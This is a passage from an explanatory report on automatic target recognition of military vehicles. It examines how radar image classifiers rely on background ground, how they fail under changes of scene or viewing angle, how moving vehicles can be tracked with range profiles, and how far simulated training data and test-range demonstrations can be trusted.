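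Shaya got a similar result with the fixed square. Accuracy was 98.5% when only the central 64 by 64 pixels were visible, against 99.1% for whole chips. More than half of that square is still ground and shadow, so this doesn't test the vehicle alone. Cutting along the outline removes the ground, but it also gives the network a clean silhouette that no sensor provides. The two methods have different flaws, but their results agree closely, which makes the conclusion fairly safe.

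Dong and colleagues found that their two networks even lost accuracy as the visible square grew from 40 pixels across to the full 128, taking in more background. Heiligers and Huizing found that the background improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, as did Shaya. Whether the background helps or hurts slightly probably depends on the network, but these networks do well on MSTAR without it.

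We therefore can't tell from a score of 99% whether a network has learned the vehicles or the patches of grass, because either would be enough to get most of that score. Finding out requires test images with different ground. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (Belloni, Balleri and colleagues, 2017) presents a new set of images made partly for this reason. It shows three scale models about 1.5 meters long, with different laboratory backgrounds and turret positions in training and test. The network that had scored 98.2% on ten vehicle types in MSTAR scored 92.5% on the three scale models. The new backgrounds explain only some of the difference, because the scale models were mostly plastic and their turrets had moved.

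### A change of scene

ATRNet-STAR, the collection on which Milligan's network scored 41%, allows a better test. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle. The T-72 and BMP-2 images in Milligan's test may have come from a setting that adds the ten MSTAR types. The five scenes are a city, a factory, woodland, bare soil and a stony area the team calls sandstone. The images cover four depression angles, two radar bands and four polarizations, and the vehicles sit at random positions in the chips. Shaya points out that the advertised total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

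Liu and colleagues trained ten networks and changed one condition at a time. Guessing would give 2.5%.

| Change between training and test | Best of ten networks |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 89.2% |
| Polarization | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Scene, from simple to cluttered | 33.6% |
| Aspect angle, from one sixth of the circle to the rest | 29.0% |

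The best networks did fairly well when the radar signal changed, but badly when the view or scene changed. Networks trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes had accuracies of 12.9% to 33.6% on city, factory and woodland scenes. The most accurate network was also trained to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. Liu and colleagues suspected that interference from the background caused the losses in accuracy.

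Shaya tested this suspicion with the same masks, now with an 80-by-80-pixel square around each vehicle. All figures are averages of three training runs.

| Test | Whole chip | Vehicle hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% |

With the vehicle hidden, the network still named 63.3% of the vehicles in familiar scenes, 25 times the rate for guessing. The position of the square contributed little, since a network that received only the position scored 5.2%. The random split probably explains much of this result. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing, so a test chip can have a nearly identical counterpart in the training set, such as the same vehicle on the same spot in another polarization.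 Using five scenes does not stop a network from relying on the background if every scene appears in both the training and test sets.

In new scenes, what the network had learned about the ground was almost useless and lowered its accuracy. Hiding the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, close to that of the best of the ten networks, without any change to the network itself. However, Shaya placed the squares using each vehicle's hand-labeled position. In the field, a detector would have to find the vehicle first.

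The misleading background accounts for only a small part of the loss, however. On held-out chips from the training scenes, the network scored 96.8% with whole chips and 94.7% with the background hidden, so the change of scene lowered accuracy by 74 and 64 percentage points respectively. Some ground remained visible even with the background hidden, because the typical vehicle's box fills only about a third of the square. Vehicles also look different in clutter, where buildings and trees cause occlusion and layover, and this would affect even a recognizer that did not rely on the background.

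Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X is a network trained first to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images and then to identify vehicles. Researchers expected this to produce better features than training on photographs. Shaya found that SARATR-X matched the other network on whole chips in familiar scenes but scored higher than it when the vehicle was hidden, at 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole chips and 26.1% with the background hidden. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that learning to fill in radar images may teach a network a great deal about grass and soil. Liu and colleagues found 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for the other kind of network in new scenes, the reverse of Shaya's ranking, so neither has a clear lead there.

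Newer methods try to separate the vehicle from the background inside the network. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) reports a 2% gain over earlier algorithms on MSTAR and a set of ship images. In 2026, Shaya still gave 33.6% as the best published result for the ATRNet-STAR scene change among networks that use radar images without phase.

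### Gaps in the depression angle

In the MSTAR test, the depression angle differs by two degrees between the training and test images. Shaya measured how larger differences affect accuracy by training networks on every combination of the four ATRNet-STAR angles and testing them on the angles left out. Each network trained on 230 chips per vehicle type, so training on more angles did not mean training on more data.

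Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Training at more angles did not help when the total number of chips stayed the same. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, while one trained at both 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%, because half of its chips came from the less useful angle. The result might be different with much more data at every angle.

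Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Networks trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, or the reverse, scored about 71%, but no network trained at another angle scored above 41.6% at 60 degrees. Shaya used whole chips in this test, and the same scenes appear at every angle, so some of the remaining accuracy may again come from recognizing the ground around the target.

Real reference libraries usually cover some vehicles from more angles than others. An air force can image its own trucks from every angle but may have images of a foreign launcher from only one. Shaya imitated this by training with images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of the other ten types at only the first, then testing at the second. The table compares accuracy on those ten types with that of networks trained without any images from the test angle.

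| Angle gap | No type has images at the test angle | Only the ten types lack them | Share of the ten types' errors that named one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° (30° to 45°) | 71.0% | 68.6% | 84% |
| 30° (15° to 45°) | 41.0% | 28.7% | 96% |
| 45° (15° to 60°) | 22.4% | 9.0% | 98% |

Filling in the library for the other 30 types made the ten incomplete ones harder to recognize. If the network's errors on those ten were random, about 77% of them would be mistakes for one of the 30, but at the largest gap almost all of them were. Shaya attributes this to the network treating signs of the viewing angle as a clue to the type. In training, only the 30 types appeared with the short shadows of a steep view, so a short shadow counts against the other ten. The network still identified the 30 types correctly 69% of the time at that angle, so a user who tested it only on those types would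 see no sign of the problem.

Shaya concludes that a gap in the library produces a confident wrong name instead of an "unknown". The experiment supports only the claim that gaps produce wrong names. The networks had to choose one of the 40 types, and Shaya reports no confidence scores, so a rejection threshold might have caught some of the errors. Shaya proposes that the computer compare the aircraft's known depression angle with that of the nearest library image of each candidate type, and send the chip to an analyst when the difference is large. This check does not depend on the network's confidence.

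## Can moving vehicles be recognized from high-range-resolution radar profiles?

All the vehicles in the MSTAR chips were stationary. A commander may care more about moving vehicles, such as a missile launcher on its way to or from a firing site, but ordinary radar imaging works poorly on them.

### What motion does to a radar image

A synthetic aperture radar collects echoes for several seconds to make one image, and the computer that combines them assumes that nothing on the ground moves in the meantime. Take an aircraft that flies at 200 meters per second, 50 kilometers from the ground it is imaging, and uses a wavelength of three centimeters. To resolve details of size δ along the flight path, it has to collect echoes over a distance of

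L = λR / (2δ)

where λ is the wavelength and R is the distance to the ground. For 0.3-meter detail this comes to 2,500 meters, or 12.5 seconds of flying. A truck that drives toward the radar at 5 meters per second covers 62.5 meters in that time, so its echoes smear across about 200 cells of the image.

The truck also appears in the wrong place. The computer locates a point along the flight path by how fast the point's distance to the aircraft is changing. The distance to a truck approaching at 5 meters per second changes at the same rate as the distance to a stationary point 50,000 × 5 / 200 = 1,250 meters farther along the path, so the computer draws the smear there.

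*An Investigation into Ground Moving Target Indication (GMTI)* demonstrates that a common image-formation method can focus a moving vehicle if the computer is given the vehicle's motion in advance. For an enemy truck, the computer would have to estimate that motion to within about a centimeter over the whole 12.5 seconds.

A high-range-resolution profile avoids most of this because it needs only a short burst of pulses. In a 20-millisecond burst, the truck moves 10 centimeters, a third of a 0.3-meter range cell, and the radar can correct for that because it measures the truck's approach speed directly. Radars that track traffic, such as the one on the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft, already send bursts of pulses to detect motion. Unlike an image, however, the profile has only one dimension, distance from the radar.

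### A vehicle in 23 numbers

The detail in a profile depends on the radar's bandwidth B, the span of frequencies it transmits. The radar can separate two echoes if they arrive at least about 1/B seconds apart. In that time a radio wave travels c/B, where c is the speed of light. The wave has to cover any extra distance twice, out and back, so the two reflecting points must be

c / (2B)

apart. With 500 megahertz of bandwidth this is 0.3 meters. A seven-meter vehicle seen end-on then covers about 23 cells, and the same vehicle seen from the side, at a width of 3.5 meters, covers about 12. An image with 0.3-meter resolution in both directions would give some 270 pixels.

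Each cell in a profile holds the sum of all the echoes from one distance. Echoes from two bright points on opposite sides of a hull add together if the points are equally far from the radar, and the profile doesn't show that there were two. Different vehicles can therefore produce similar profiles from some directions, as *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) points out.

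Still, 23 numbers could in principle distinguish a great many vehicles. If the radar could reliably separate just three strengths in each cell, there would be 3²³, or about 94 billion, possible profiles. But a single vehicle produces so many different profiles that vehicles are hard to tell apart.

When the vehicle is side-on to the radar, a reflecting point at its front and one at its rear are seven meters apart across the line of sight. If the vehicle turns by 2.5 degrees, one point moves 7 × sin 2.5°, or 0.3 meters, closer to the radar relative to the other, which is one full range cell. The strength of an echo changes much faster than its position. When the two points share a cell, a turn of 0.12 degrees takes the interference between their echoes through a full cycle.

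Even if a vehicle is stationary, its aspect angle changes by 0.23 degrees every second as our aircraft flies past at 200 meters per second. Two profiles taken a second apart will therefore differ in their fine detail, and Levin and Kay treated all the looks in a practical system as independent. Jacobs and O'Sullivan, in *High resolution radar models for joint tracking and recognition*, called identification from profiles "notoriously difficult", largely because of this variability.

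### From echoes to a match

Before the computer can compare anything, it has to separate the vehicle from the ground. This kind of radar sorts echoes by distance and by range-rate, the speed at which the distance changes. But Doerry (2009) explains in *Clutter in the GMTI Range-Velocity Map* that even stationary ground appears to move, at a speed that depends on where in the radar beam it lies. If our aircraft points a beam one degree wide to its side, the ground at the front edge of the beam approaches at 1.7 meters per second, and the ground at the rear edge recedes at the same speed.

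A truck driving straight at the radar at 10 meters per second is moving fast enough for its echo to be easily separated from those of the ground. If it drives within 10 degrees of straight across the line of sight, however, it approaches or recedes at less than 1.7 meters per second, and its echo is mixed with those of the ground. In this example, the radar loses the truck on one heading in nine, always when the truck is seen from the side.

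A radar with several receiving antennas can cancel much of the echo from the ground. In the displaced phase center method, a second antenna reaches the point where the first one was a moment earlier, and the computer subtracts one set of echoes from the other to remove those from stationary objects. According to *Decision-Level Fusion Performance Improvement From Enhanced HRR Radar Clutter Suppression*, typical clutter suppression methods also remove part of the vehicle's own signature. The paper's alternative uses more receiving channels and preserves more of that signature. It improved identification but left slightly more noise.

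O'Brien (2005), in *Performance Analysis and Algorithm Enhancement of Feature-Aided-Tracker (FAT) Simulation Software*, an MIT thesis on Lincoln Laboratory's tracking software, describes how a computer compares a new profile with a stored one. The computer slides the new profile along the stored one until they line up, then scales it to allow for differences in the radar's gain. It measures the remaining mismatch by mean squared error, as image template matchers do, but weights each cell according to the noise level. Because the scaling discards the overall strength of the echo, a large vehicle can match a small one if their echoes form similar patterns.

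Averaging several bursts smooths out some of the speckle. O'Brien used five per look. More bursts would give a cleaner profile, but the radar would spend longer on each vehicle and return to it less often, which makes the vehicle harder to track.

The last thing the computer needs is the aspect angle, which it can estimate from the vehicle's motion. A vehicle usually drives in the direction it points, so its track shows its heading. Subtracting the radar's bearing from that heading gives the aspect angle, and the computer can then skip all the stored profiles from other directions.

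The computer then combines looks. Suppose two vehicle types are equally likely at first, and each look multiplies the odds in favor of the right one by 1.5. After one look, the right type has a probability of 60%. After ten independent looks, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. This is why Levin and Kay wrote that one profile is generally not enough to classify a vehicle reliably and that correctly combined looks can improve accuracy dramatically.

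The same multiplication also compounds an error that repeats from look to look. If the reference tank carried fuel drums and the tank on the road does not, each look may favor the wrong type by 1.5 to 1, and after ten looks the computer will give that type a probability of 98%. More looks reduce random error, but they don't correct a mismatch between the library and the target.

### Moving targets, parked vehicles

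The Air Force Research Laboratory studied these profiles in its System Oriented HRR Automatic Recognition Program. Williams and colleagues reported a first assessment of template-based recognizers for the program in 1998. The laboratory wanted recognizers that would work under MSTAR's extended operating conditions. But no statistically significant collection of data on moving ground vehicles was available, so Williams, Westerkamp and colleagues used the public MSTAR data in *Automatic target recognition of time critical moving targets* (2000). This was an interim step toward finding out whether distance information alone was enough to distinguish ground vehicles.

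Lincoln Laboratory also made profiles from MSTAR images. In *Superresolution HRR ATR with high definition vector imaging* (2001), Nguyen, Benitz and colleagues sharpened these profiles with a superresolution method before comparing them with templates. Sharpening significantly increased the share of vehicles classified correctly, but Nguyen and colleagues put more weight on achieving the same accuracy with less demand on the radar.

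On four types of MSTAR vehicle, a profile classifier with an "unknown" option was right about 80% of the time. SAIP's image classifier had scored 93.9% at 0.3-meter resolution, with ten target types and two confusers. The tests differ too much to show exactly how much accuracy is lost without the second dimension, but the profile classifier scored lower with far fewer types to tell apart, which is discouraging for identifying vehicles from profiles.

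Profiles made from images of parked vehicles also have the problem with the grass, because any ground left in the cropped image adds to the profile. A tracking radar would have removed most of the ground return by its range-rate.

DARPA then sponsored a data collection for this purpose, called Moving Target Feature Phenomenology. In 2000 an X-band radar imaged nine military vehicles at depression angles of 8, 10 and 17 degrees. The set included images of moving vehicles, but when O'Brien used it to test Lincoln Laboratory's tracker, the laboratory's software could make profiles only from the images of parked ones. Most of those vehicles had not been imaged from every direction, so only two types had enough coverage to use.

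O'Brien's examples show a Scud launcher and a ZSU-23/4 antiaircraft gun. At the profiles' one-meter resolution, the launcher, about 13 meters long, covers about 13 cells end-on, and the gun covers six or seven. From most directions, length alone would nearly be enough to tell them apart, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a T-72 can be told from an M1.

A moving tank's profile probably doesn't look like just a noisier version of a parked one's, as the tracker's designers assumed it would. The upper part of a moving track travels forward at twice the tank's speed, while the part on the ground stands still. A radar that keeps only echoes with the speed of the hull will lose some of the echoes from both parts. The hull also rocks on its suspension. When it pitches by one degree, a point 2.5 meters above another moves about four centimeters relative to it along the line of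 sight. This is more than a wavelength, so the interference between their echoes changes. Profiles from the moving vehicles in the DARPA set could have shown how much these effects matter.

Differences between individual vehicles also affect recognition. Rear fuel drums that stick out by a meter would add about three cells to a 23-cell profile, a much larger share than they take up in an image. Such drums had already caused problems for SAIP's image classifier, and they would probably cause more for a profile classifier.

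Engineers who worked on aircraft had the same difficulty. In NATO's *Non-Cooperative Air Target Identification Using Radar* (1998), a research group that had met since 1984 lists changes in aspect angle and underwing loads as problems for range profiles, and describes creating reference databases as still unsolved. The group had first chosen to study how the turning parts of jet engines modulate the echo, because that pattern should not depend on the aspect angle and needs only a fairly simple database, but trucks do not produce it.

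### When the heading is wrong

A tracker estimates a vehicle's velocity with a Kalman filter, which takes a weighted average of the vehicle's predicted position and the radar's measurement. The tracker then uses the direction of that velocity as the heading. If the estimate of sideways speed is off by one meter per second, the heading is wrong by about 6 degrees for a vehicle moving at 10 meters per second, and by about 27 degrees for one moving at 2.

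O'Brien found that this error drove the performance of the whole system, and that the expected error fell exponentially as the estimated speed rose. The original software compared each new profile with stored ones within 10 degrees of the estimated aspect angle. With about 1,000 stored profiles per vehicle, this meant roughly 55 comparisons for each type. For a slow vehicle, the right profiles often lay outside that window, so the software chose the best match from profiles taken at the wrong angles. O'Brien instead used the expected error to decide how widely to search.

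The software used profiles in two ways. In classification-aided tracking, it compared each new profile with the library and updated the odds that the track belonged to each type of vehicle. It was then more likely to link detections that seemed to be the same type. In signature-aided tracking, it compared each new profile with the one it had stored for each track on the previous scan, so it needed no library.

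In one illustration, two vehicles have driven so close together that either new detection could belong to either track. The software scores the mismatches on a logarithmic scale, where a lower score means a closer match. One pairing scores 0.79 and 0.71, and the other scores 1.09 and 1.59. The software adds these scores to the evidence from position and speed and selects the first pairing.

O'Brien also had the computer collect profiles of each vehicle while following it, so that signature-aided tracking could compare a new profile with more than one earlier profile. If the new profile differed too much from the collection, the computer discarded the collection and started again.

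| Change to the tracker | Reported improvement |
|---|---|
| Aspect search adjusted to expected heading error, with a library | 70% in vehicle classification; 12% in linking detections to tracks in ambiguous situations |
| Same knowledge applied to signature comparison | 3% |
| Profiles collected while tracking | 6% in realistic situations, 9% at best |
| All changes, against the earlier profile-aided tracker | 6.3% in linking detections to tracks; 13.6% in realistic traffic |
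| All changes, against tracking by motion alone | 28.8% in linking detections to tracks |

The 70% gain mostly reflects how much incorrect headings had hurt the first version. It came from a test with two vehicle types that are easy to tell apart, and the traffic was also simulated, mostly on a road map of the San Diego area.

The classifier could also label a vehicle "other". Its designers had set the statistics for that label by comparing the library's vehicles with one another, so "other" described a vehicle that differed from a Scud launcher about as much as a ZSU-23/4 does. A long civilian truck might well resemble the launcher more closely than that and be mistaken for it. Widening the aspect search would increase this risk, because the truck would be compared with more stored profiles and could match any of them.

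### Naming a vehicle or keeping hold of it

Kahler and Blasch (2008), in *Robust multi-look HRR ATR investigation through decision-level fusion evaluation*, argued that profiles contain enough information to distinguish targets, whether to help maintain a track or to identify the vehicle. These two tasks place very different requirements on that information.

To identify a vehicle, the computer compares its profile with references from another vehicle, probably recorded by another radar, and must reject every truck and tractor that isn't in the library. To maintain a track, it compares the vehicle's profile with one recorded from the same vehicle a few seconds earlier. The fuel drums, dents and toolboxes that distinguish one T-72 from another make identification harder but help with tracking, where the computer has to rule out only the few vehicles close enough to be confused with the one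 it is following.

The reported results favor using profiles for tracking. In simulation, Levin and Kay found that a tracker aided by profiles could tolerate at least ten times the traffic density of one that used motion alone. The advantage shrank but did not disappear once they counted the extra radar time that profiles require. No comparable result supports using profiles to name vehicles from a long list. Researchers gained a common starting point for that task in 2008, when Kahler, Querns and Arnold, in *An ATR challenge problem using HRR data*, released a public data set with a baseline algorithm and its single-look scores.

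Identification and tracking also depend on each other. The computer can combine ten profiles to identify a vehicle only if all ten came from that vehicle, and a reliable identification would help confirm this. Jacobs and O'Sullivan therefore estimated a vehicle's type and its changing orientation together, from the whole sequence of profiles. A joint estimate can recover from a doubtful profile, but if two vehicles' tracks are swapped unnoticed, the computer will use each vehicle's profiles to identify the other.

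Profiles are least useful to a tracker at a crossroads, where it most needs help. The Lincoln Laboratory software ignored the stored profile if the aspect angle had changed by more than 10 degrees since the last scan, because a vehicle's profile before a right-angle turn is a poor guide to its profile afterwards. The library still covers the new direction, but the Kalman filter assumes that vehicles drive straight at a constant speed, so its heading estimate is likely to be least accurate just after the turn. In a convoy of trucks of the same type, knowing the type doesn't help, and only small differences between individual vehicles can keep the tracks apart.

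At Sandia National Laboratories, Koudelka, Richards and Koch (2007) proposed using differences between radar profiles to tell vehicles apart, in *Multinomial pattern matching for high range resolution radar profiles*. When motion alone could not separate several vehicles' paths, the computer would compare profiles to work out which pieces of track belonged to the same vehicle.

When a vehicle stops, the radar loses track of it, because its echo then has the same range-rate as the ground around it. Kahler and Blasch noted that stationary vehicles can yield profiles too, so the radar could in principle look for the same profile among parked vehicles. But by then the driver may have raised a missile, unloaded the truck or parked it under a tree, any of which could change the profile.

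## Could simulated imagery stand in for field data?

Every recognizer described so far needed images of more vehicles, in more places, seasons and conditions, than anyone could collect. Researchers hoped to supply the missing images with physical models, painted terrain boards and computed scenes.

Ratches and colleagues reported that by 1997 the Army was already moving toward computed scenes, because of cost, for its most ambitious databases, which were meant to cover all vehicles in all locations and weather. The night-vision laboratory was also developing a computerized version of its terrain board. The program would generate a scene, apply the characteristics of a chosen sensor and run a recognizer on the result.

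### Two Army findings that seem to conflict

Ratches and colleagues wrote in 1997 that recognizers' performance had been "statistically identical" on terrain-board images and equivalent thermal images. In 2011, Ratches called simulated imagery a problematic substitute for real imagery. Detection rates on the two were similar, but false-alarm rates were very different.

The later statement appears to rest on *Performance of an automatic target recognizer algorithm* (Walters, Hoover and Ratches, 2000), which compared a recognizer's performance on real imagery and on two versions of synthetic imagery. Ratches's summary gives no figures and does not indicate whether the synthetic scenes produced too many false alarms or too few.

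Both findings can be true, because the 1997 statement doesn't specify the measure of performance. The factors it lists as matched between the two kinds of image, such as the targets, their distance, their thermal condition and their arrangement, all concern the targets. If "performance" meant the detection rate, the two findings agree.

Unlike a computed scene, the terrain board was a physical object in front of a real camera, so its images had real camera noise and texture, and only the heat was imitated, with paint. A computed scene has to generate the noise, texture and heat from formulas.

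"Statistically identical" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because it means only that the experimenters found no significant difference. A recognizer could detect 80 of 100 targets on the board and 70 of 100 in the thermal images, and the difference would not be significant by the usual 5% standard. Ratches and colleagues gave no sample sizes with the claim.

### How a good picture of a tank can come with the wrong false alarms

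Ratches suspected that the synthetic backgrounds contained different target-like regions from real ones, and added that computed noise can differ significantly from a real sensor's. The suspicion about backgrounds is plausible. A modeler knows which tank to draw and can check the drawing against photographs, but nobody has a list of everything else in a landscape that might resemble a tank and cause a false alarm.

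A simulated background can even match the average and standard deviation of the real ground's brightness exactly and still give the wrong false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector marks any pixel more than 3.5 standard deviations brighter than the average of the ground around it. If the simulator draws pixel values from a bell curve, about 230 of every million background pixels will pass the threshold. If the real values tail off exponentially, about 11,100 per million will pass, 48 times as many. A tank that stands out by six standard deviations passes in both cases, so the detection rates would match, as they did in the Army's comparison, despite the difference in false alarms.

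The ground near a vehicle also affects how well people can identify it. *Comparison of ID performance using real and synthetic imagery* describes a test in which trained observers identified vehicles in real thermal images and in images from the Army's Paint the Night simulator. Observers performed similarly on the two sets only when the simulated images had enough detail in both the vehicle and its immediate background.

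### Real radar chips and their computed twins

In 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a dataset for comparing simulated radar images with measured ones. It pairs measured chips, some from the public MSTAR set, with computed chips of the same vehicles from the same angles. The public part has 1,345 pairs showing ten vehicle types.

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how its makers tried to remove every avoidable difference between the simulated and measured images. They corrected computer models built during the MSTAR program, then used photographs and notes from the original flights to set the doors, hatches and equipment as they had been at the time. They checked the positions of surfaces down to the scale of the radar's wavelength. They put much less work into the ground, which they simulated as flat and slightly rough,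 with no rocks or plants.

In the usual test, a network trains only on computed chips at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and must then identify the vehicles in measured chips at 17 degrees. The dataset's makers found that a network trained on measured chips was nearly perfect, while one trained on computed chips did much worse. In a first attempt at the problem, Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the ... (SAMPLE) challenge problem*, reduced the graininess and the number of brightness levels in both kinds of image and transferred clutter between them. These changes helped when the network had no measured chips to train on.

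The largest early gains came from making training harder. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) started with a network that scored 64% on the measured chips. They added random noise to the training images, switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout), and trained it to be slightly less than certain of each label (label smoothing). Together, these changes raised the score to 91%, and averaging the answers of several networks raised it to about 95%.

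In *Soft Segmented Randomization*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) attributed much of the gap to ground clutter, which was less grainy in the computed images than in the measured ones and differed in average brightness. Eight networks trained on the unaltered computed chips scored between 36% and 79%. When the researchers randomly varied the clutter's brightness and contrast during training, left the vehicle's strongest echoes mostly alone, and added noise, the same networks scored between 88% and 95%.

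In ResNet18, a common network, varying the clutter without adding noise raised accuracy from 52% to 90%, while adding noise alone raised it only to 62%. A smaller network, AConvNet, gained more from noise. Kim and colleagues chose the noise level after trying five values, so if they compared those values on the measured test chips, the final scores are slightly too high. *IRASNet* (2024) reports 97.4% accuracy for a network designed to suppress clutter in its internal features.

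### Computer models from the internet

These scores depend on how closely the SAMPLE models match the vehicles in the test. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, pointed out that an air force would rarely know an enemy vehicle well enough to model it that closely. They also objected that SAMPLE covers only 70 of the 360 degrees around a vehicle, leaving out the views from directly in front, behind and the side, and that its makers had shifted each measured chip to line the vehicle up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is.

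Camus and colleagues therefore computed new training images from vehicle models found on the internet. Their bulldozer model was 30 centimeters too long, the fuel drum on their T-62 was too high, and the simulation treated a wooden log on the ZSU-23/4 as metal. They tested the networks on the standard MSTAR chips, which show each vehicle from all sides. The table compares the results with those on SAMPLE. For the last column, the team also shifted the training images at random to make the networks depend less on the vehicle's exact position.

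| Training method | SAMPLE | Internet models | Internet models, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special technique | 63.8% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.1% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |

Adversarial training slightly alters each training image in whatever way most reduces the network's accuracy, then trains the network on the altered images. It was only moderately successful on SAMPLE but was the best method on the harder test. Noise and dropout raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on SAMPLE but lowered it by 13 points with the internet models and random shifts.

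A poor simulator could have caused the low scores, so Camus and colleagues also trained on SAMPLE's own simulated images. They undid the alignment of the measured chips and added measured chips of other T-72s and BMP-2s. Accuracy fell from almost 95% to 66%. The training images came from the same simulation as before, so the earlier scores must have depended heavily on the alignment and the matched vehicles.

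The 2022 team reached 75% with its internet models by combining adversarial training with random changes to the simulated conditions. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, reached 87%, again with models from the internet and no measured training images. They randomly varied the resolution, clutter, sensor noise and vehicle position. Their new simulator computed 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, while a set of the same size had taken two weeks on two ordinary computers in 2022.

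That speed let the team study radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning to the radar. Networks trained on simulated images without these bounces scored 77.9% on the measured chips, and simulating perfectly flat ground raised this only to 79.4%. With rough ground, the score ranged from 82.3% to 86.4%, depending on the size and spacing of the bumps. Part of a vehicle's signature therefore comes from the soil under it, so a simulator can't render the vehicle correctly on the wrong surface. The team then trained on nine kinds of rough ground at once, which gave 86.5% without anyone having to guess the right one. Averaging five networks gave the final score of 87%.

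The 87% accuracy is still twelve points below the 99% that networks reach after training on measured MSTAR chips, but the 2026 networks faced a harder test because they had never seen the individual test vehicles or the grass around them. Their score may therefore be the more useful guide to how well a network would recognize an unfamiliar tank. It might be slightly too high, because the team used scores on the MSTAR chips to choose how finely the simulator sampled each vehicle, though accuracy barely changed over a hundredfold range of that setting.

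### Comparing recognizers, training them and predicting results

The Army meant its terrain board for comparing recognizers, and simulation has an advantage there because the experimenter can change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Edwards and Vollmerhausen (*Use of synthetic imagery in target detection model improvement*, 2001) used Paint the Night to show people the same scene and target through sensors with different resolution and noise. *Multidimensional Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation* (Kolodzy) described a compromise at Lincoln Laboratory, an electronic terrain board built from detailed laser, infrared and visible measurements of real scenes. Engineers could modify the measured images to find out which changes a recognizer was sensitive to.

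A comparison of this kind is fair only if the simulator's errors affect all the recognizers about equally, and they may not. Jones and Bhanu had to change a recognizer that did well on simulated tanks before they used it on real ones. The ranking of noise and adversarial training also reversed, so a developer who had only SAMPLE would have chosen the method that later did worse.

Errors in simulated imagery matter less in training than in testing. A developer who doesn't know how rough the ground will be can train a network on nine simulated surfaces of varying roughness, and it may still recognize targets if the real roughness falls within that range. A modest set of measured images is then enough to check whether it does.

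Predicting field performance leaves no such room for error, because the simulated score is itself the prediction. The 2026 experiments give a rare measurement of how far off that score can be. Camus and colleagues simulated a version of each of the 3,203 measured test chips, at the same angles, on newly generated rough ground. They then altered the simulated chips to make them harder, to imitate the difference between simulation and reality. The networks trained on all nine surfaces averaged 93.6% accuracy on the simulated chips and about 87% on the measured ones, so the simulated error rate was only about half the measured one. One likely reason is that the training images and simulated test images shared the same vehicle models, including any mistakes in them.

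None of these radar scores measures false alarms, because every chip contains a vehicle on the target list. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio's *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* extends the collection with the rest of the public MSTAR data and proposes experiments with confusers and with other versions of the targets. The confuser experiments test whether a recognizer can reject the wrong vehicle after someone has cut it out of the scene. To predict a false-alarm rate, a developer would have to simulate imagery of many square kilometers of countryside, including the sheds, rocks and farm machinery that a detector might mistake for targets.

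## How did contractor demonstrations and test ranges produce optimistic claims?

Simulation could not predict field performance, so a company that wanted to demonstrate its recognizer had to fly it, usually over real vehicles on a test range. Even an honest demonstration of this kind can lead the customer to overestimate the recognizer.

A company might park five vehicles on a range and fly past each of them 20 times. Its recognizer might name the vehicle correctly on all 100 passes and raise no false alarms in the five square kilometers it searches. How much this proves depends on how the company chose the vehicles, the ground and the threshold, and on what it counted as an error.

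### Five vehicles, a hundred passes

A recognizer that is right 98% of the time still has a 13% chance of a perfect score on 100 passes. Statisticians therefore calculate a lower bound, the lowest true success rate at which a perfect score would still happen one time in twenty. For n independent passes, the 95% lower bound is the value of p for which

pⁿ = 0.05

If a recognizer correctly names the tank on all 100 passes of a demonstration, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy is 97%, assuming the passes are independent. Repeated passes over the same five tanks are not independent. A recognizer that names a tank correctly will probably do so again ten minutes later, because the tank's equipment, the ground and the weather have hardly changed. A customer who wants to know whether the recognizer will work on a different tank has seen only five examples, which lowers the bound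 to 55%.

The truth is probably in between. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of passes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes per vehicle and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, the 100 passes count as about 21 independent ones and the bound is 87%. The company can't estimate ρ from its own demonstration because every pass succeeded, leaving no variation to measure.

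According to Schachter's *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on ATR testing, scorers usually count the same vehicle as a new target in every image in which it appears, so the reported number of targets can exceed the number of vehicles. Schachter also explains that vehicles are scarce because a test may have to pay for the range, foreign vehicles, their drivers and a ground crew, as well as the aircraft's flight hours. Flying over the same T-72 again costs far less than adding a second one to the test.

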